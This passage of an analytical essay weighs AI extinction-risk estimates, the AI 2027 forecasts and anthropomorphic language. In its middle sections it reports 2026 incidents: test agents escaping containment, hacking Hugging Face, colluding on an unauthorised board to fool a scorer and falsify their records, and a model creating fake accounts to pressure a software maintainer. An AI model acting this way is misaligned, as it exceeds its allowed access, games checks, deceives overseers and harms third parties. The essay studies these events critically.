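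How one treats uncertainty about the inputs also matters. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI forecasting, lets the conditional probabilities range widely and arrives at a best estimate of 1.6 percent. Bates argues that averages mislead here, and that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. That can be true even if the danger is not small. If nine of ten equally likely worlds have a risk of 0.1 percent and the tenth has a risk of 50 percent, the typical world is very safe, but a person who doesn't know which world they live in faces a risk of about 5.1 percent. That average is the relevant number for deciding how much to spend on precautions.

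Carlsmith's table makes it easy to see where people disagree. A reader persuaded by Marcus that nobody has explained how a machine would get from having a motive to winning might give the fifth premise 2 percent, which lowers the result to about 0.26 percent if everything else is unchanged. That reader and Carlsmith can then argue about the fifth premise, which is more useful than comparing totals.

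Carlsmith himself is uneasy because the whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", the sort of vision of the future that generally turns out wrong. He also says he discusses it mostly with people who already worry about it.

### Should a government act on such a number?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments basing policy on extinction forecasts, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise or to companies using it. They argue that a government must be able to justify restrictions to the people affected, and they see only three ways a forecaster could provide that justification.

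One way to estimate a probability is induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. For human extinction by AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The pseudonymous writer titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths so far to give a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems rather than the ones people fear.

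Researchers can deduce the risk from asteroids using a trusted model. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Even if they are right about the brain, their estimates don't address whether people could control such a system.

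That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Evan Hubinger's "greater than 10%" and Carlsmith's 5 percent are both numbers of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor's most original argument is that a good record on other questions, which is how the best election forecasters earn trust, can't justify trust in forecasts of very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One reports it faithfully, while the other never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of ranking the faithful one higher, assuming questions of every degree of likelihood and a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

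The number is that high partly because their two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, as people in a tournament do, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent. The bias is therefore detectable in principle, but the argument holds in practice because nobody has a thousand resolved questions about unlikely events that resemble AI takeover.

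One reply, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) from the podcast Doom Debates, accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and can apply to a one-off event. The accusation is largely mistaken, since they accept that unique events can have probabilities and object only that the ones given for extinction lack support. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, answers that numbers make forecasters accountable, because they let others track who has been right about AI progress. That is a fair defence of forecasts about next year's models, but a weaker one of extinction forecasts, because nobody would be alive to check them if extinction happened.

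The most awkward reply is that refusing to give a number still implies one. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a disaster worth $100 trillion. A government that turns it down as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.02 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader who commented on the essay raised a related objection, asking how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

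Critics of extinction percentages have a point even here. The implied probability depends on how well the measure would work, which may be harder to know than the risk itself. Another commenter pointed out that an asteroid has a natural baseline, the chance of impact if people do nothing, but AI has none. Companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers won't pay for a product that ignores them. Legislators can't use a p(doom) to judge what a law would change unless it specifies what people are assumed to do about the danger.

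*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, recommends using forecasts as scenarios to plan for. The "AI 2027" team makes a similar point when it compares its work to war games. On this view, a scenario deserves a plan if it is plausible and would matter a great deal, even if people disagree about its probability. A vivid scenario can therefore be useful to a government that trusts no percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their commenter's amendment that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high seems right too.

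### What people say when someone asks them

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and a slightly different wording of the question produced a median of 10 percent. Advocates of precaution often cite these figures, and it is remarkable that half of the respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 5 percent or more.

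Other answers to the same questionnaire give reasons not to rely heavily on the extinction percentages. The median date by which machines would do every task better than people was 2047, which Sarma and colleagues note was 13 years earlier than in a survey only a year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, but the two dates are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues, in a report mostly drafted by language models under human direction, attribute the gap to the time that economic adoption takes. But both questions asked what machines would be able to do, and the survey told respondents to ignore adoption. More likely, many respondents had no settled view and the wording of each question shaped their answers. The extinction percentages probably deserve the same caution.

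In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament paid 169 people to make forecasts, argue with one another for months and revise their estimates. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and most of the others were specialists in particular risks. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median superforecaster said 0.38 percent and the median AI specialist 3 percent. A quarter of the specialists said 12 percent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hardly anyone changed their mind, despite payments for persuading others, and that the written explanations are the sort of speculation anyone might offer.

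Superforecasters and specialists both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, were further off. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of that happening so soon, and specialists 8.6 percent. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, superforecasters had given a 9.3 percent chance to the result AI achieved by mid-2025, and specialists 21.4 percent. These results weaken the case for preferring the lower extinction estimate, which Narayanan and Kapoor had made on the ground that trained forecasters generally beat experts in a field. They don't establish the higher estimate, because someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't cause extinction.

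Later forecasters erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey designed to track something close to the "AI 2027" worldview. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025, but it reached only 81 percent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) reports that they also predicted only about half of what the leading AI companies earned.

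### The model behind "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" came with five research supplements and a computer simulation, which helped persuade many readers that it was more than a story. The computational physicist titotal criticized the simulation in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), but examined only the part that forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person.

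The simulation starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In early 2025 that length was about 15 minutes at 80 percent success, and it had been doubling at a fairly steady rate. The "AI 2027" forecasters put about 40 percent probability on continued steady doubling and about 40 percent on a curve where each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

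This accelerating curve has a strange property. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.65. The intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months, therefore, an AI on this curve can do tasks of any length, whatever its starting ability. A Reddit user reran the simulation starting with an AI that could do 15 nanoseconds of work instead of 15 minutes. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

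titotal accepts that a model can behave absurdly at its limits and still be useful over a few years. But almost nothing supported this curve over others. titotal fitted another accelerating curve to METR's eleven data points about equally well, and it put the length of tasks AI could do by 2030 at a few months, where the original put it at infinity. The steady-doubling case also accelerated, because the simulation added a speed-up from AI helping with research. The team's preferred version appeared to be based on a fit to a benchmark called RE-Bench, but the code did not use that fit and instead used dates the forecasters had chosen. A graph the team had circulated as its prediction did not come from the model.

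Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments. They admitted that the graph was misleading, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and paid titotal a $500 bounty. But they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that their model was still the least bad one available. Their revised version, already under way, moved the median to 2029 or 2030, with a 25 to 40 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2027.

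Outside commentators disagreed about how much damage this did. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the critique but argues that titotal demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts most of it, and its author had already turned off the accelerating curve while trying out the code, because the curve looked suspicious. Probably the most accurate description came from a commenter who said the team believed on general grounds that powerful AI might come soon, and used the model to check that this didn't conflict with known trends. That is a reasonable use of a model, but if the description is right, the charts give readers little reason to believe the forecast beyond the judgement of the people who drew them.

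### How the date misled, and how the predictions fared

Press coverage of "AI 2027" shows how a vivid scenario can distort people's sense of probability. Lifland told AXRP that when the team began writing, the story's timetable roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031; 2027 was only the single most likely year. When the team published longer timelines that winter, the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed the possible destruction of humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected that they had never been confident of 2027 and had said so repeatedly. However, they had put the year in the scenario's title, and most people will remember that better than a footnote about medians.

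Their past forecasts show how much a careful person's estimates can change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. By January 2026 it had drifted back to December 2030. His timelines shortened again that spring, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers.

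To its authors' credit, the scenario makes dated predictions, which can be tested more directly. This table draws on the authors' February and August 2026 reviews.

| "AI 2027" | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion of annualised revenue for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | October 2025 |
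| Leading American company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months on one index, which may understate the gap |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| Leading company secure against criminal syndicates and insiders in 2026 | Doubtful |

In February Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Treating each prediction separately instead gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the range at 70 to 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They judged the scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", very accurate and its account of mid-2026 more of a miss. Their largest error was on public opinion, because the survey they had chosen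 showed no rise in the importance people attach to AI, though they suspect they picked a poor survey. As of late November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, had published no later update of its timelines. Some of the scenario's 2026 figures are for the end of December, including a market value of $2.5 trillion for the leading company.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, but the predictions are public and most of the outcomes are easy to look up. The result is good for a forecast made in April 2025, and clearly better than the superforecasters' result on mathematics. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three further methods, based on coding speed, company revenue and METR's task lengths, gave almost the same answer as one another. But he had chosen the inputs to all three by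 judgement, and Lifland and colleagues concede in a note that they may have unconsciously leaned towards what they already believed.

The predictions scored so far are also the easier half, which extended existing trends, and they have held up fairly well. The probability of extinction depends on the later steps, in which AI takes over the research, deceives its makers and outmanoeuvres two governments. Events since 2025 bear mainly on Carlsmith's first two premises, which he already thought likely, and provide much less evidence about the two he put at 40 percent.

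## Do the stories depend on treating software as a mind?

Verbs that normally take a person as their subject are most common in the later steps of a catastrophe scenario, where a system hides its aims and outwits the people in charge of it. In "AI 2027", for example, Agent-4 lies under questioning and looks after its own interests. Linguists object that the scenarios use such verbs where they should give an argument. If they are right, anthropomorphism is part of what makes the scenarios believable, and careful rewording would leave much less to fear.

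### How readers put a speaker behind the text

The objection goes back to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The paper is not about extinction but about the problems with building ever larger language models, including the electricity they use, the prejudices they pick up from the web and the harm to people who take fluent output at face value. Bender and her colleagues argue that a language model strings together pieces of language according to how they combined in its training text, "without any reference to meaning". In the title, "stochastic" means partly random, and "parrots" refers to the birds' ability to repeat words without meaning anything by them.

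The image rests on an account of how people understand one another. Listeners cannot see what a speaker means, so they infer it from the words and from guesses about what the speaker knows and is trying to do. People do this so automatically that they keep doing it when the words come from a program. Joseph Weizenbaum saw this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements back into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months but still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone.

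Bender and Alexander Koller made the point more technically in 2020. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages by undersea cable, and a very clever octopus that taps the cable. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. Small talk goes well because the other islander supplies the meaning of the octopus's replies. Then that islander, facing a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

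Once readers imagine a speaker behind a program's text, words like "wants" and "deceives" look like observations. If the program outputs a false sentence, readers can infer that it lied, then that it had a motive, and then that it was plotting. This language also shifts responsibility from people to software. When Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a bad software match, "the algorithm got the wrong man" would have been a natural headline, but it leaves out the officers who made the arrest and the company that sold the software. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna extend the complaint to the term "artificial intelligence" and call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines", a phrase that doesn't suggest a mind.

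The impression of a mind is poor evidence of one, since people would have that impression whether or not the software had a mind. It doesn't follow that the impression is always wrong, or that the software is harmless.

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott suggested a way to test whether a description depends on treating software as a mind. His colleagues were giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL and then crediting the programs with understanding. McDermott told them to rename the part G0034 and see whether anyone was still impressed. Catastrophe scenarios pass this test only in places. "G0034 hates its makers" means nothing, but "G0034 gives different answers when its input shows that someone is checking, and the difference makes correction less likely" is still alarming, though clumsy. Biologists similarly say that some orchids deceive wasps by growing flowers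 that look and smell like a female wasp, and nobody takes them to mean that the orchid has a plan.

### Are a machine's goals causes of anything?

The writer Richard Seymour makes a more exact objection in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that a language model has no more of an internal goal than a thermostat does. He describes it as a fixed function that runs afresh each time somebody uses it, with no inner life and nothing that persists over time. Seymour accepts that researchers may talk about a model's goals, because doing so predicts its output well in the circumstances they have tested. He objects when a goal that was only a label for a regularity is then treated as a cause that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on, resisting changes to its objective and gathering resources. He thinks extinction warnings rely on this mistake.

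This challenges a central assumption of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. If a system's final goal is just a summary of its past output, we can't infer anything from that goal about output nobody has seen yet.

The thermostat is an awkward example for him, though. Its setting is a physical state, and turning the dial from 18 to 25 degrees makes the room warmer, so the setting is a cause even if the thermostat has no wishes. A thermostat can't find another way to heat the room when the boiler breaks, but a route planner can do something similar. If a driver asks for directions to a distant airport in an electric car, the planner adds a charging stop the driver never requested, because the car can't get there without one. Any software that searches for ways to reach an outcome will produce intermediate goals like this, and it doesn't need desires to do so.

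Seymour is partly right about persistence, because the trained network doesn't change between uses. But in an agent, a control program, often called a harness, runs the network repeatedly, feeds its earlier output back into it and carries out the steps it generates. The computer scientist Cal Newport concludes that malicious intent in such systems is "a nonsensical notion given their static architecture". He may be right about malice, but a plan can persist because text the network produced in the first hour of a task can still be part of its input in the tenth.

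### Dennett's intentional stance, and what the argument needs beyond it

Seymour takes the phrase "intentional stance" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance predicts a chess computer's moves from its circuits and voltages, which is hopeless in practice. The design stance relies on knowing what the programmers built each part to do. Someone taking the intentional stance assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, works out the best move, and predicts that one. This method works very well against a good program and takes a few seconds.

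Dennett held that when the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the pattern it describes is real, and there is no deeper fact about whether the system "really" has beliefs. Philosophers such as John Searle disagreed. On their view, a machine has no purposes of its own, only those of the people who build and use it. Seymour sides with them when he says that any goals a language model had would be human purposes reflected in its design. Both sides can predict the same behaviour, so a reader can assess the danger without settling the disagreement.

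Dennett also worried about chatbots. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, he warned about "counterfeit people" and wrote that even experts find it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance towards anything that seems to talk sensibly. Bender makes a similar point. People take the stance towards a system that talks whether or not doing so helps predict its behaviour, which is a good reason to judge the system by what it does over many trials and give little weight to how it comes across in conversation.

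Parts of the extinction argument depend very little on treating software as a mind. The claim that AI will outdo people at research is about performance. The claim that a capable system will gather resources depends on the system finding effective means to some outcome, which a route planner does on a tiny scale.

Dennett's intentional stance alone cannot support the claim that the system's goals will differ from ours. Someone might predict a system correctly for years in offices and laboratories and still have no grounds for saying what it would do in charge of factories. The predictions carry over only if whatever produces the system's behaviour stays the same when the setting changes. The last step, that nobody can stop the system, also requires its behaviour to stay directed at one outcome for months, across thousands of copies, while looking harmless to the people who check it.

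These requirements include a stable mechanism but not consciousness. Whether training produces such a mechanism is an empirical question that the choice of vocabulary cannot settle. Seymour's doubt is therefore a fair objection to a confident prediction of takeover. It applies equally to a company's promise that its AI will behave well, because that promise also rests on regularities that staff observed in tests.

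### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of nearly 900 exercises in which a model has to use a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The models were not supposed to have internet access, but some of them got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible.

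Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes the disclosed damage as limited, with several credentials and a small set of internal datasets affected and no sign of tampering in the company's public models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) later reported that the agents had also reached other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

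Nearly everyone described the event as if the software had a mind. Newport quotes The Hill, which reported that agents "went rogue", and the Associated Press, which brought up *The Terminator*. Reassuring coverage also attributed mental states to the software, as when Fortune (2026) told readers that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account. Two of its authors work at METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, reading records of what the agents did. They estimate that about 1,200 agents, most of them running the unreleased model, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared message board. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

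The instructions allowed only one route to each flag and warned that any other would count as a failure. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that the permitted route could not work for perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for a general way to fool the automatic scorer, and the attack grew out of that search. Its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. The accounts that circulated in July, in which the models broke in to steal the answers, were wrong about the purpose.

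The evidence also counts against Fortune's version. The investigators read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces before it acts, and concluded that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it because it would help the others' research into cheating. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents always tried to deceive the scorer, not a human.

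Some agents even risked failing their own task to get information for the others, which makes it hard to sum up what the agents wanted. Someone who assumed that each agent wanted to pass its own test would have predicted this behavior wrongly, and would have done better to assume that the agents wanted to help one another cheat. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain the behavior, but investigating that was outside the agreed scope.

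OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, and the investigators could not run the unreleased model themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models involved. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reviewing, and they worry that its summaries are too charitable or make the coordination look more impressive than it was. A linguist would find this admission remarkable, because a language model helped write the account of what other language models were thinking.

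### Two readings of the same break-in

Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, responded in late July with *A big week for AI denialism* in Platformer. Eryk Salvaggio wrote *Models Don't Go Rogue* in Cybernetic Forests about a month later, after OpenAI and the METR team published their reports.

| | Salvaggio | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| Why it happened | OpenAI optimised a model to find exploits, switched off its safeguards and set tasks with no answer and no way to quit | OpenAI trained models to achieve objectives, and they go to greater and greater lengths to do so |
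| Oversight | OpenAI did not even monitor the run | OpenAI left the models unattended for days |
| Words like "rogue" | They make the system scarier than it is and hide the people who built it | Arguing over definitions is a way to avoid the underlying problem |
| Main worry | People give up their own judgement and then blame the machine | A model that can break out will soon be able to do much more |

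Salvaggio accepts that models have changed since 2021 and that rewards for correct answers have taken them beyond repeating patterns in their training text. But they still work by predicting the next word, and "1,200 agents" mostly means one model running 1,200 times, which Salvaggio calls a "stochastic flock". Running more copies gives more chances to catch a mistake, but the copies can also all make the same one.

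This point is a useful correction for anyone who pictures a society of independent minds, but a risk researcher can accept it and be more worried as a result. When nine in ten agents join an attack, the problem is partly that they are so alike, since a thousand human employees would probably have included someone who called the police.

Newton responds to three objections that readers posted on Bluesky. Some called the attack a marketing stunt, and Newton points out that OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and ended up with law enforcement involved. Others said that agents have no agency, and Newton replies that a company can be responsible for its models without having them fully under control. One reader said that the models had merely absorbed hacker stories and science fiction. Newton answers that a company under attack has little reason to care where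 the idea came from or whether the attacker is sentient.

That last reply holds from the victim's point of view, but the source of a behaviour matters a good deal to someone trying to remove it and prevent the next attack.

Two of Salvaggio's factual claims need qualifying. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, but Wijk and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol was the publicly deployed model, and they understood that the unreleased model was not a version trained simply to obey either. Any restraint the models had learned in training was therefore presumably still present, but it did not prevent the attack. There was also some monitoring. Axios reports that on 27 June, well before the attack, a security tool raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. This second correction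 arguably supports Salvaggio's argument, which is mainly about people's decisions.

Salvaggio's account of the mechanism is also hard to reconcile with Seymour's. Salvaggio quotes an agent that noted the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Salvaggio's view, there is no hidden reasoner behind such sentences. The model proceeds by generating language, and each phrase makes some continuations more likely than others, so the language "is the reasoning". But then the sentence that sets the aim helps cause the actions that follow, whether or not the model has a mind. A critic who accepts this account can't also dismiss the text as mere words.

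The experts Scientific American interviewed were similarly divided over the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, rejected it: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant malicious goals. Both thought the agent had gone to lengths nobody wanted. Hobbhahn is more convincing on the narrower question of whether it did as it was told, since the instructions ruled out other routes to the flag and certainly didn't include another company's servers.

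### Were the models only playing a part?

An incident in Britain the same month bears on the idea that such models are acting out a story. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a similar hacking exercise. The testers had switched internet access on and some safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says that no real-world harm resulted.

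A defender of the model could say that it thought the whole thing was a game. In August the institute said the evidence on what the agent "believed" was mixed, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. The defence has some force in four separate cases that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines. The test instructions in those cases described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet.

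In October the institute published results from replaying its own incident in simulated copies of the original test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often claimed in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI adds that telling the model outright that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Models from other companies gave similar results.

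Taking the pretence away did not reduce the attacks, although it should have if a belief that it was all pretend had been driving them. The model's conclusion that the people were simulated was true in the replays, though its reasons were bad, and false in the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

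In ordinary psychology, a person who knows an act will hurt someone, and would rather not hurt anyone, holds back. In the replay, Mythos 5 told the researchers that its attacks hurt people and then carried them out anyway. Bender could fairly say that the answer was text and that no one should have taken it for testimony. A risk researcher could say that the attacks continued whatever the text said, and that this is the worrying part. The replay supports both points. It gives much less support to the idea of a coherent character with a secret plan, since a good schemer would presumably not make that admission and then attack in front of the researchers.

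Anthropic called the conduct in the original incident "a severe form of dishonesty". McDermott's renaming would leave only the claim that the system produced false identities that could mislead a maintainer. To say that the system has a dishonest character is a further inference, and a company that makes it ought to say what it would predict about the next test.

### Where the wording changes the remedy

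OpenAI's first statement called the Hugging Face break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In Lawfare's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the law professor Kate Klonick argues that "the apology doubles as an advertisement." In her view, the company turned a story about poor containment into one about a product so capable that it accidentally hacked a real business. OpenAI then invited the victim into its programme for trusted users of the same models. Klonick sees this as criti-hype, in which a warning about a technology also promotes it, though she does not think anyone staged the attack.

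Newton had considered a similar argument and doubted that any benefit to OpenAI could outweigh the risk of owning a model it can't control. That doesn't fully answer Klonick, whose claim is about how a company in trouble chose to describe its trouble. It isn't known whether the description won any customers. Klonick quotes a security specialist, Jake Williams, who asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again.

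Klonick's larger concern is the law. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make large AI companies build the means to shut down or restrict their systems. One sponsor, Ted Lieu, said that "Powerful AI systems can go rogue." Klonick replies that a kill switch addresses the problem of an over-powerful machine, which is how OpenAI had framed the incident. She thinks the incident revealed a more ordinary failure, in which a company disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its containment and exposed an outsider to harm, with no outside oversight. She would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits of testing practices, security standards for internal tests and clear liability for harm to third parties, none of which requires lawmakers to hold a view about machine minds.

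The June alert supports her argument, because a switch is useful only if someone decides to press it, and the staff who could have stopped an evaluation saw no need to. But she overstates the contrast, since by her description the bill would also require companies to report safety incidents.

Klonick concluded that the models got out because someone left the door open, and that Congress should regulate the door. She wrote before the METR team published its findings, and her conclusion now looks incomplete. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them went on to attack a company after producing text that called the attack out of scope. Better security would leave that tendency in place for the next system, which may have internet access for good reasons. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that stronger security controls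 alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Those who call the behaviour misalignment therefore want something done about training or the pace of development. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* stresses that nobody instructed the models to attack, and argues that future systems which pursue goals just as determinedly could cause a catastrophe. It predicts more escapes unless developers slow down. METR has asked for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them, and The Decoder keeps the quotation marks around "motives". METR could make the same request without that word by asking which features of the training made the behaviour likely. Someone at OpenAI chose those features, so Salvaggio, who wants attention on the engineers, has as much reason as METR to ask. OpenAI's list of things to improve, quoted by TechCentral.ie,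 includes alignment as well as protections during testing and monitoring.

Treating software as a mind can also make people too trusting, though the critics mention this less often. A configuration error left the British exercises with no apparent solution, and many of OpenAI's had none either. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had not told the models to avoid social engineering, or manipulating people to get past security. The institute explained that, before the incident, it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. The testers had in effect relied on the training to work like a conscience, and left out an instruction they would hardly have omitted for ordinary hacking software.

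## Are extinction warnings a sales pitch?

Klonick's complaint that OpenAI's apology was also an advertisement draws on an idea older than ChatGPT. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour quotes the definition in Jacobin, and since September 2026 he and other writers have used the term to criticize people who say that AI could kill everyone.

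### Criti-hype before the extinction scare

Vinsel was writing mostly about outsiders, the academics and journalists who accepted entrepreneurs' promises that driverless cars, AI, the sharing economy and cryptocurrencies would soon transform society, but predicted that the transformation would be horrible. One of his examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary in which former employees of technology companies describe social media as a machine for steering what people think and do. Another was Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which credits Google and Facebook with great power to predict and modify behaviour, a claim much like the one Facebook makes to advertisers.

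Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* relays a sharper version from the writer Cory Doctorow, who describes a "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps "flogging to investors". The ray is Doctorow's name for Meta's supposed technology for making people buy things, which is claimed to be astonishingly effective. If it doesn't work, critics who warn the public about it are giving Meta free marketing.

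The charge depends on that "if". Hype is exaggeration, so a warning counts as criti-hype only if it overstates what the technology can do. Someone who proves that AI companies profit from talk of superhuman machines still has to show that the talk is exaggerated. Vinsel could point to driverless cars, which repeatedly failed to arrive when predicted. Writers who apply his term to extinction warnings need comparable evidence about AI.

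The meaning of "criti-hype" has also drifted. A Vice podcast notice introduced the term by remarking that people predict ruin "when they're selling something". *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, defines it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of technology. The critics Vinsel described were mainly gullible, and most had only books and research proposals to sell. Jones instead accuses insiders of doing it knowingly, which is a more serious charge and requires evidence about their motives.

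### "Doomers" and "boosters"

Bender and Hanna make the broadest version of the argument in *The AI Con*. They argue that "doomers", who expect AI to destroy humanity, and "boosters", who expect it to solve humanity's problems, both believe that a single, enormously powerful thing called AI is coming and that little can stop it. On this view, the public debate between the two groups leaves out anyone who doubts that such a thing exists.

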